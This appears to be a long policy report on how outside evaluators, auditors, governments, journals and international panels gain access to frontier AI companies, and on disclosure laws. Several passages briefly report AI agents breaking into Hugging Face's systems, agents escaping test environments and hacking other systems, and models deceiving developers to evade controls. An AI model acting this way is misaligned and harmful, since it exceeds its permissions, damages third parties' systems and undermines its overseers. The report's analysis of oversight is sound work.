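On-site evaluation can be safer for a company than remote testing, since evaluators use company laptops and fewer secrets are sent over the internet. But an on-site evaluator may also overhear an engineer explaining a training method. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor. With strong enough restrictions, they argue, an evaluator could be less of a risk than the company's own employees, who may be free to move straight to a rival. This is a good argument, since so much knowledge already leaks through staff. But California's courts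 might not enforce the waiting period.

Legal exposure may worry companies more. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and outside evaluations create similar documents about a company's failures. But evaluators may also find a weakness before it causes an incident. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident had temporarily slowed its model development and "incurred great cost", so an earlier review could have saved the company far more than it cost.

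Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of publication of an outside review. At the first level, the public doesn't even learn that a review took place. The second gives only the company's name and the review's purpose and dates. The third, a summary report, adds the main findings, the access the evaluators had and their recommendations. The fourth, a detailed report, also gives the evidence and reasoning, so readers can judge whether the conclusions follow.

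A company that mainly wants to look responsible would do best with the bare statement, because it gets credit for inviting evaluators whatever they find. Charnock and colleagues warn that this could create a false sense of security. They recommend detailed reports at least every three months that the company has no right to block.

They also describe a compromise that would remove much of the bias from silent exit. The company could block publication of the findings, but the evaluators would still announce the purpose and dates of the review. In the example of ten companies, readers would know which three companies' results were missing. The companies would reveal no trade secrets and could still withhold a report they considered unfair.

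But a company that chooses when to invite evaluators may not need to block anything, because it can ask for a review when it expects a good result and put it off when it doesn't. A fixed schedule or a permanent team prevents this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to a permanent team with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk assessors. OpenAI's Sam Altman later promised evaluators employee-like access too.

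Under Amodei's proposed terms, Anthropic could redact information that is commercially sensitive, legally privileged, confidential to someone else or important to security, but it could not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. These terms would protect safety findings from redaction much better than the terms of the OpenAI review did. They would do little to protect capabilities research, because nearly all of it is commercially sensitive.

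### Audits and levels of access

Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI partly because of its limits on publishing, later led dozens of co-authors in writing the proposal *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). They accept that many technical details should stay confidential, but want independent auditors to see them in confidence. The auditor would publish a summary or redacted version of its report, while the company's board and sometimes a regulator would get the full report.

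The proposal has four "assurance levels", which indicate how far an auditor has to take the company's word. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors would see more private information and look at the whole organisation. At the highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to audit at the top two levels, so for now a company determined to mislead its auditor might succeed.

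Auditors could also examine training processes and how a company divides its computation between projects, if the purpose of the audit required it. METR's questionnaire did not include a general question about training. Companies might give auditors this access because they already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict agreements. The public would learn whether a claim was true without learning how the company trains its models.

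If companies choose and pay their auditors, they can look for lenient ones, a problem that METR's pilot didn't have in the same form. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts that prevent this, and research into other ways of paying auditors.

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that included independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it came with no means of enforcement (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), though there is no deadline for finishing the audits. A company that has to find an auditor within weeks, before the profession has settled its standards, will have a lot of say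 over what the auditor examines.

Evaluators and companies also need a common language for how much access an evaluator had. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

- At AL1, evaluators can question the model and read its answers, with minimal information about how it works.
- At AL2, they also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and get substantial background information.
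- At AL3, they can examine all of its internal workings and train it further, with comprehensive information about its data and safeguards.

Deeper access helps evaluators find dangers that simple questioning misses. It can also help a company by correcting an exaggerated estimate of danger that might otherwise delay a profitable product. But an evaluator with AL2 access might work out a model's size and parts of its design from its output probabilities, much as Carlini's team did with OpenAI's models. An evaluator who works for several companies could also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

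Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and AL3 for models far more capable than their predecessors. But such a large improvement probably comes from a valuable new method, so the company will be most reluctant to give deep access when evaluators most need it.

Time is often the tightest limit on outside evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluator Apollo Research each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A company that wants to keep to its release date can weaken an evaluation by starting it late, even if it grants every request the evaluators make.

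### Testing by governments

The British institute and its American counterpart, a centre in the US Commerce Department, test models before release under voluntary agreements. Government testers can draw on resources that private evaluators lack, such as classified knowledge of weapons, and companies have reasons to want a government's goodwill. giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* describes a May 2026 agreement in which the three companies give the American centre early versions of their models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the order on the review of frontier models that President Trump signed in June 2026.

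The public knows very little about the terms. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House completed a voluntary framework for this testing in August 2026 but shared it only with selected companies. The framework was still unpublished in September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. METR at least told its readers what the companies could remove, but nobody outside the American arrangement can tell whether a company can block a finding or whether the government plans to publish any findings.

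A government can also stop a company from taking part in an assessment in another country. In late September that year, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute before American officials had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason as "because they're American companies". The White House also wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

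The companies reportedly did not object. Anthropic restricted the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute. The White House's request may therefore not explain both refusals.

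The administration reversed its position in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). American companies may again give the British institute early access to their models, but the reversal does not require them to. Their long cooperation had been easy to interrupt because the institute had no legal right to the models.

Government testers can also face pressure from their own government. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked officials at the American centre to report informally to one of its offices. While a private evaluator may be too lenient with a company to keep its access, a government evaluator may be too lenient because its political superiors want the industry to succeed, or too harsh on a company they dislike.

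### Who has stayed out

Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese developers are missing from METR's Frontier Risk Report. Some companies that turned down the Stanford index gave a reason, but under METR's terms outsiders can't tell whether a missing company refused, left or was never invited.

A company that stays out of one arrangement may still accept another. Microsoft and xAI agreed to testing by the American government, and their leaders, Satya Nadella and Elon Musk, have expressed general support for embedded assessments. xAI also signed the White House accord, but Microsoft and Amazon have not. The public record doesn't show whether a company that stays out of an arrangement prefers a government that keeps its findings private to a nonprofit that publishes them, or has just been slower to reach an agreement.

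Companies that stay out have an advantage as long as participation is voluntary. Charnock and colleagues point out that a well-intentioned company that invites evaluators takes on legal and reputational risks that its more secretive rivals avoid. Anthropic similarly got bad publicity when it published its tests on blackmail. A company with weak safeguards has even more reason to stay away, because it also has more to hide.

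Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies financial reasons to accept audits. Governments could require an audit before they buy AI systems, especially for defence or health care, and could require the companies to carry insurance against AI risks. Insurers would then have their own reasons to ask for evidence. Companies could still refuse an audit, but they would lose government contracts.

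## Journal peer review and international scientific panels

A company that refuses outside auditors may still accept journal referees or an international panel because neither puts many of its trade secrets at risk, though this also limits what referees and panels can find out.

### The review of DeepSeek-R1

In September 2025, *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1, a reasoning model the company had released that January. According to Newsgd, the journal highlighted R1 as the first major language model to go through formal peer review. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* says AI companies rarely open their models to outside scientists in this way.

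Eight referees read the manuscript, and *Nature* published their comments with DeepSeek's replies. They wanted to know more about the training data and the model's safety, and whether R1 had already seen the test questions. They also objected to wording that made the model sound human. DeepSeek toned down the wording and added several things that its January preprint had lacked:

- Turning the base model into R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours, which comes to $294,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. This leaves out the much larger cost of training the base model.
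- For reinforcement learning, DeepSeek listed roughly how many questions it had used in each subject. To keep test questions out of the training data, it had removed any text that shared a run of ten words with one. It conceded that this wouldn't catch paraphrases.
- In new safety tests, DeepSeek judged the model to be about as safe as a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and safer with a separate filter that screens conversations.

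DeepSeek did not publish the training data. The omission mattered most for an accusation in the press since January, when OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models, but acknowledged that the base model had probably absorbed some AI-written text from the web. The referees could not check either statement against the data. One of them, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, still found the denial plausible because other labs had followed DeepSeek's recipe and got good results without OpenAI's help.

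*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, published on a site run by *Nature*'s publisher, faults DeepSeek's paper for possible contamination of the training data and for limited safety tests, and questions the review process. The complaint about data is fair. But the paper's main claim is that reinforcement learning can teach a model to reason, and other researchers could test that because DeepSeek had described the method and released the weights. Replication was already confirming the result, and peer review added useful detail.

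### Why a market leader gains less

DeepSeek risked very little by submitting the paper, because it had published the method eight months earlier and rivals learned almost nothing new they could use. It also had a reason to want peer review, which could help dispel a lot of doubt about its costs and originality.

Suppose a claim about a model would bring in $100 million in extra business if every potential customer believed it, and proportionately less if only some did. Before any review, 40% believe the challenger's claim and 90% believe the market leader's. If publication in a good journal raises both figures to 95%, the challenger gains $55 million and the leader only $5 million. The leader also has more to lose from review, because its methods are still secret and the people best qualified to referee its paper often work for its rivals or may soon.

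Peer review is also slow. The review of R1 took about five months from submission to acceptance, and the paper came out two months later, after DeepSeek had released an updated R1. A lab that replaces its best model several times a year would get the review's results after it had stopped selling the model.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have put a flagship language model through journal review since then, though Google DeepMind still publishes papers on specialised systems such as AlphaFold in journals.

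Labs can get some results checked faster without a journal. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that he had used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous open problem. *Frontier models, transparency and trust* (Hammersley, 2026) describes how he included links that let anyone check the calculation, and how mathematicians confirmed it within a day. A claim about training data could not be checked through a link, so peer review would add most for such claims, which the leading labs are least willing to submit to it.

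### Who sits on the panels

Two international bodies now assess the evidence on AI for governments. The older body produces the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments announced at a summit in Britain in November 2023. The British government commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the report.

The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026. Its writing team has more than 30 members, none of whom lists a frontier developer as an employer. Staff from eighteen companies commented on the draft, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Governments and international organisations also nominate experts to an advisory panel that gives technical feedback. The listed nominating countries include China but not the United States. The writers consider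 all these comments and have full discretion over what to print.

The UN's panel is newer and admits company employees as full members. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that founded the panel, provides for 40 experts to serve three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the panel's *FAQ*. The Secretary-General proposed 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The United States objected, and the Inquirer reported that an American representative complained about "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members.

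Oweke notes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. The panel's *Panel Members* page lists their employers as Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. The panel also includes an executive at the Russian bank Sberbank and the founder of Alibaba Cloud, who now runs a Chinese research laboratory. No member works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

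Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, and two of its other members are senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*. The UN panel cites that report. Governments should therefore not treat agreement between the two bodies as confirmation from two separate groups of experts.

### What the panels can't obtain

Neither panel can require a company to disclose anything. The General Assembly asked the UN panel to synthesise "existing research" and allowed it to consult outside experts informally, but gave it no right to see company records. Bengio and colleagues likewise say their work synthesises existing research. Both panels therefore depend on what companies release by choice or because a law requires it.

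Having company employees as members doesn't solve this, because their duty of confidentiality to their employer still applies on a UN panel. A researcher from Google DeepMind may know that a draft is wrong about how labs train their models, but at best can steer colleagues away from the mistake without explaining why.

The panels acknowledge the problem. In its July preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote that "government experts primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share". It concluded that, without independent testing like that done on drugs and aircraft, assurance that AI is safe depends largely on developers' goodwill. Its table comparing open and closed models lists "nothing substantial" as what is open about a proprietary model. The first full *International AI Safety Report* made a similar point in January 2025.

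The UN panel doesn't say which findings it would change or strengthen if it had the missing data. Its section on evidence gaps gives seven examples, such as effects on employment, energy use and biological weapons, but none concerns unpublished research at the labs. A list of specific requests would be more useful. If the panel asked each company how much computation its internal models had used, for example, readers would at least learn which companies had declined to answer.

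In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that the panel is inconsistent because it criticises developers for assessing themselves but relies on evidence from developers and groups close to them for its own claims about what AI can do. This criticism applies much more strongly to tests of internal models and safety tests that only the company has run than to public benchmarks, which outsiders can rerun on a released model.

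The panel's first thematic brief, the *Thematic Brief on AI Agents* (September 2026), shows how secrecy in one assessment carries over to the next. It examines the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, drawing on disclosures by both companies and on METR's investigation. OpenAI had been able to redact almost any non-public information from METR's report, so the panel relied partly on evidence that OpenAI had already edited.

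### How the ozone panels got companies to take part

Companies have given expert panels much more help on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) than on AI. These cheap chemicals were used in refrigerators, foams, spray cans and electronics factories, and they were destroying the ozone layer. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve production by 1999 and to review that target with the help of expert panels.

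One panel under the Montreal Protocol had to work out which uses of CFCs industry could give up, and how soon. Many of the people who knew the answer worked for companies that made or used the chemicals, so the organisers recruited them to the panel's committees. In 1989 the panel concluded that countries could cut CFCs by at least 95% by 2000. A year later, governments agreed to phase them out by that date. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson gives these technology assessments much of the credit for how quickly governments tightened the treaty.

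Companies benefited from taking part for three reasons. First, they expected regulation whether they helped or not, because the treaty already required cuts and the scientific evidence against CFCs was getting stronger. Second, the large producers had substitutes to sell. CFCs were a commodity with thin margins, while the new refrigerants sold for several times as much and few companies could make them. Third, the panel's view of what was feasible affected deadlines and exemptions. If a company stayed away, its deadline might be based on what its competitors had told the panel, and it might not be able to meet it.

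Companies could also help without giving away their most valuable secrets. The panel needed to know whether a substitute worked, how toxic it was and when it would be available, but not how to manufacture it. The producers shared the cost of toxicity tests while still competing on manufacturing. Electronics companies went further and told one another how to clean circuit boards without CFCs, because they made their money from telephones and computers rather than from cleaning.

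The first of these conditions holds only partly for AI. Companies expect more regulation, but no treaty sets limits that are scheduled to tighten. The United States, home to most of the leading labs, has objected to the UN panel, so it is unlikely to press those labs to help the panel.

The second hardly holds, because a lab can't sell a safe substitute for capability the way DuPont could sell a new refrigerant. The nearest equivalent is better safeguards. A company that is ahead in monitoring its agents, for example, would gain from a rule that made all its rivals do the same, so it would have a reason to show a panel that such monitoring is practical.

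The third condition is mostly unmet too, though governments could change that fairly easily. The UN panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, and no deadline or exemption depends on its findings. If regulators promised to base their technical requirements on what a panel judged feasible, a lab that stayed away would leave its rivals to tell the panel what the industry can do.

Even then, the comparison suggests that companies would take part in only some kinds of assessment. Like the ozone panel, an AI panel could ask whether a safeguard works and what it costs, and companies could often answer without revealing how they train their models. But a panel assessing how fast capabilities research is moving would need details of that research, which are the equivalent of a chemical company's manufacturing process.

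### Whether companies steer the conclusions

Companies may use their place on a panel to protect their own interests, and the ozone case gives some support to this objection. Chemical producers had good reason to favour the substitutes they planned to sell, including HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 1992 Greenpeace commissioned a refrigerator that used ordinary hydrocarbons instead, and that design soon became standard in much of Europe. Governments did not agree to phase down HFCs until 2016. Industry experts can correctly judge that a change is feasible but still overlook options that nobody in their industry profits from.

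The four employees of American technology companies on the UN panel can't outvote their 36 colleagues, but they might still soften a passage that everyone else wants to finish. Outsiders can't tell whether this has happened, because the preliminary report presents a "broad consensus" and doesn't record who disagreed about what. Members must disclose their interests to the UN, but Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel hasn't published their declarations. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. Tucker and colleagues also want a committee that can make members stand aside from topics where they have an interest. This seems a small restriction to accept in order to keep people who know how the labs work.

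The UN panel's funding is a separate concern. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, alleges close ties between the panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses. The panel lists the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as its donors, but doesn't say how much each gave or on what terms.

Influence can also show in how a panel describes a problem. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the brief on the Hugging Face incident treats a company's failure of oversight as a technical problem with its model, which draws attention away from who should be liable. That framing may well suit OpenAI, but it isn't good evidence that any company shaped the brief. Bengio has warned for years about losing control of AI, and few companies would choose to have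 the UN describe their agents as a warning to the world. The panel also attributed such behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training and deployment.

Keeping company employees off a panel would remove only the most visible kind of influence. The *International AI Safety Report* has no writers from frontier developers, but it still relies on system cards and test results that those developers selected. A company that wants a favourable conclusion can usually influence it more by deciding what to publish than by arguing over a draft.

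A panel's best protection against relying on one company's account is evidence from someone with different interests. On the ozone panel, electronics companies that wanted to stop using CFCs could contradict a producer who said that was impossible. In the 2026 incident, Hugging Face had its own records of the break-in and published a detailed timeline, so the UN panel didn't have to rely on OpenAI's account alone. But nobody outside a lab has comparable records of how the lab trains its models.

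## Compliance with voluntary promises and with disclosure laws

Governments, unlike scientific panels, can force companies to disclose information. They began by asking for promises, and companies mostly kept the ones that required little of them. Europe and California have since passed laws with penalties, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. These laws mainly require companies to report on risk, and the public learns very little about capabilities research from them.

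### What companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitment most relevant to disclosure was to publish a report with each significant new model. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes its terms. The report should cover safety evaluations, serious limitations, effects on society such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Companies could withhold findings about dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and with one another. The eight commitments did not include explaining how a model was trained.

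At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies initially signed a longer list of promises. Each agreed to publish a framework explaining how it would assess severe risks, at what threshold a risk would become intolerable, and what it would do then. If a company couldn't keep a risk below the threshold, it would not develop or release the model. The text in ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also commits companies to public transparency about all this, except for sensitive commercial information whose disclosure would do harm disproportionate to the benefit to society. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, companies were still expected to share such details with governments or other trusted bodies.

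The exception is reasonable in principle, but the company itself weighs its losses against the benefit to everyone else, and it knows its losses much better.

### Scores for the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator separately. They agreed on 76% of them and settled the rest with their co-authors.

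The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places.

Every company reported its model's capabilities, which also helps advertise the model. Even OpenAI missed two of the seven points for public reporting, because the researchers found too little about its model's limitations and appropriate uses. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let American officials test their models.

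Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which can't be right, because eleven companies scored zero and the other five scored at most 67%, so the average is at most 21%. Companies did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%, partly because those without models that generate sound or images got the points anyway. The eight companies with such models averaged 84%.

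These scores measure published evidence, not compliance itself. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish, so a company could have kept the other seven without leaving public evidence. Security is a likely example, since Wang and colleagues acknowledge that fully describing a company's safeguards could weaken them.

The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything. OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-4 four months before making the promises. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group scored higher because its business practices fitted the commitments better.

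### Frameworks that are hard to break

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks that 12 companies published after the Seoul summit. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere's lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could improve a lot by copying one another.

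The low scores are partly to be expected, because the field is young, whereas nuclear engineers have had decades to work out their rules. The vague wording is harder to excuse. Under most frameworks, the company "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate". All 12 frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk is too much. Promises this vague are hard to break, and outsiders would struggle to prove that a company had broken one.

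The study covers only what companies wrote down, and a company may act more or less carefully than its framework requires. By the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral and Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments but published no framework.

### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

It is much easier to check whether a company has published a report. In late March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model, without a model card. It described the release as experimental, although the public could use it. On April 2 a spokesperson told Fortune that the card was "forthcoming", and a week later it still hadn't appeared. Google didn't answer when Fortune asked whether British or American government institutes had tested the model.

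Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that Google DeepMind published a six-page model card about three weeks after releasing Gemini 2.5 and a longer report in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused the company of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. They asked it to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had tested Gemini 2.5.

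Google eventually published its safety report, and the Seoul text set no deadline. But a safety report is most useful to people deciding whether to rely on a model, and by late June people had been using this model for three months. The answer Google gave in August about testing would also have been useful to the public in April. Either the testing happened after April or Google saw no need to mention it then.

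OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that spring without a safety report, saying it was "not a frontier model". The company had a good argument that this complied with the White House commitments it signed in July 2023, because they covered only models more powerful than any already released, and OpenAI's reasoning models did better than GPT-4.1 on many tests. A company can sell a widely used product without a report and still keep a promise this narrow.

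### Weaker pledges to pause

Pausing development could hurt a company far more than publishing a report. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. OpenAI's framework, for example, now lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The institute's reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pauses in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backslid. The institute is hardly neutral, since it has campaigned for a pause, but anyone can compare the old and new documents, and Anthropic announced its change publicly.

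Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, tests hadn't shown clearly when a model crossed a threshold. For instance, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out a strong argument that the risk was low but didn't prove that it was high. Second, governments had been slow to act on safety. Third, a company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states isn't currently possible.

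One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A company that pauses alone bears the whole loss, while the danger from its rivals remains. OpenAI's framework gives a similar reason for its exception, but OpenAI says that before loosening a requirement it would confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly.

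Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, write that the old policy also gave Anthropic a motive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, since crossing one could force an expensive pause. They also point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors weren't meeting similar standards. Many people had nevertheless taken the pledge as binding. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to a mast.

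Anthropic partly replaced the pledge with disclosure. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, along with safety goals on which it grades its own progress. It can redact intellectual property from the reports. Under the February version of the policy, it had to bring in an outside reviewer only if a model was extremely capable and the redactions were significant. (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) replaced that version in July.)

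Explaining a risk is much easier for a company than stopping because of it, so other companies may find this exchange attractive too. Outsiders gain from it if the reports are candid. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think an honest policy was better than a pledge the company wouldn't keep. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker pledge without the reports.

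### What the laws require

A company that breaks a voluntary promise loses only some reputation. A law can add a penalty and assure each company that its competitors must disclose the same things.

| | EU AI Act and its code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | A summary of the training data; under the code, summaries of safety frameworks and model reports where these help to reduce risk | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same as in California |
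| What officials get | Technical documentation, including training methods; full safety frameworks and model reports; serious incidents | Regular summaries of risk from internal use, normally every quarter; critical safety incidents | Quarterly summaries of risk from internal use; critical safety incidents |
| What a company may withhold | Trade secrets, from the public; officials can see them but must keep them confidential | Trade secrets and security details, from published documents, with a reason for the redaction | Much the same as in California |
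| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Position in December 2026 | Duties apply since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The European law requires the most detail about capabilities research. A developer has to document its model's architecture, main design choices, training methods and the amount of computation used. But the Commission's AI Office sees this documentation only if it asks, and then has to keep it confidential. The public gets the summary of training data, which names large public datasets and the most heavily used websites. The developer doesn't have to explain how it filtered the text or in what proportions it mixed the sources, so rivals can't use the summary to copy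 how it prepared its data.

Under SB 53, a company that redacts trade secrets from a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. Readers then know that something is missing, which makes it harder for the company to hide a result by pretending it never ran the test.

California and New York define critical safety incidents narrowly, as four kinds of event. One covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and two others require death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably count only under the fourth. Companies must report an incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either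 state if lives are in imminent danger. The European code allows between two and 15 days, depending on severity.

For a company with annual revenue of $30 billion, the largest European fine would be about $900 million. A Californian fine of $1 million would equal about 18 minutes of revenue, so it would hurt the company mainly through bad publicity.

SB 53 also allows penalties for a company that breaks its own framework, though only the state's attorney general can bring a case. This gives some force to what used to be a voluntary document, but as Stelling and colleagues note, it isn't clear what counts as a violation. In February 2026 a watchdog group, The Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that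 the wording had been ambiguous. After such a dispute, lawyers will probably advise companies to write vaguer frameworks, so enforcement could make these documents less informative.

Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies' agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. An investigation would show how much the Commission can make an unwilling company reveal.

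### Who refused the European code

Signing the code of practice is voluntary, but companies must comply with the AI Act whether or not they sign. A signatory can show that it complies by following the code, while other companies must show it another way. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the whole code. Meta declined in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act.

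xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It called the copyright provisions an over-reach and said that other parts would harm innovation. The two chapters it refused cover copyright and the technical documentation of models, where a company has to say most about its training data and methods. The theory of proprietary costs would predict this choice, although copyright lawsuits are just as good an explanation. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have taken no public position.

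### Whether disclosure has improved

There are some signs that the laws have had an effect. In March 2026 Anthropic updated a separate framework for complying with them, and in April Google DeepMind and Meta updated theirs. The laws also create duties that some companies hadn't accepted voluntarily. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of incidents, but SB 53 now requires it to report serious ones. But companies were publishing and revising safety frameworks before these laws applied, and would probably have continued without them.

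Companies that signed the European code also disclose slightly more. Of the eight companies in both the 2025 Stanford index and the institute's list of signatories, the four that signed in full averaged 35 points in the index and the other four averaged 26. This doesn't show that signing made them more open, because a company that already discloses more has less to lose by signing. All four had scored higher in 2024, before the code existed. Mistral signed but scored 13 points lower than Meta, which refused.

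That index also doesn't show that the laws failed, because it came out in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect and before the Commission could impose fines. A fairer test would compare the same disclosures before and after each law, at companies just inside and just outside its scope. For example, SB 53 requires a framework from a developer with revenue of $550 million but not from one with $450 million. However, hardly any frontier developers have revenue close to that threshold.

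### Models that stay inside the company

SB 53 requires a company to publish a report when it makes a new frontier model available to others. If only its own staff use the model, the company gives the state a confidential summary of the risks but does not have to publish a report on that model. The AI Act applies mainly to models placed on the European market and exempts research and testing before that point, so how far it applies inside a company is open to dispute.

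This gap grows as companies keep more of their best models to themselves. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources in November. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and people there were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. The sources are anonymous, but neither company denied having such models in its reply.

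Published safety tests may also be run under different conditions from those in which staff use the model. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that models inside the labs often run without the usual safeguards (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards in the test from which its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI has also disclosed that outside testing of one model finished only after a period of broad internal use. The Future of Life Institute found no other company that explained how its outside tests related to internal use.

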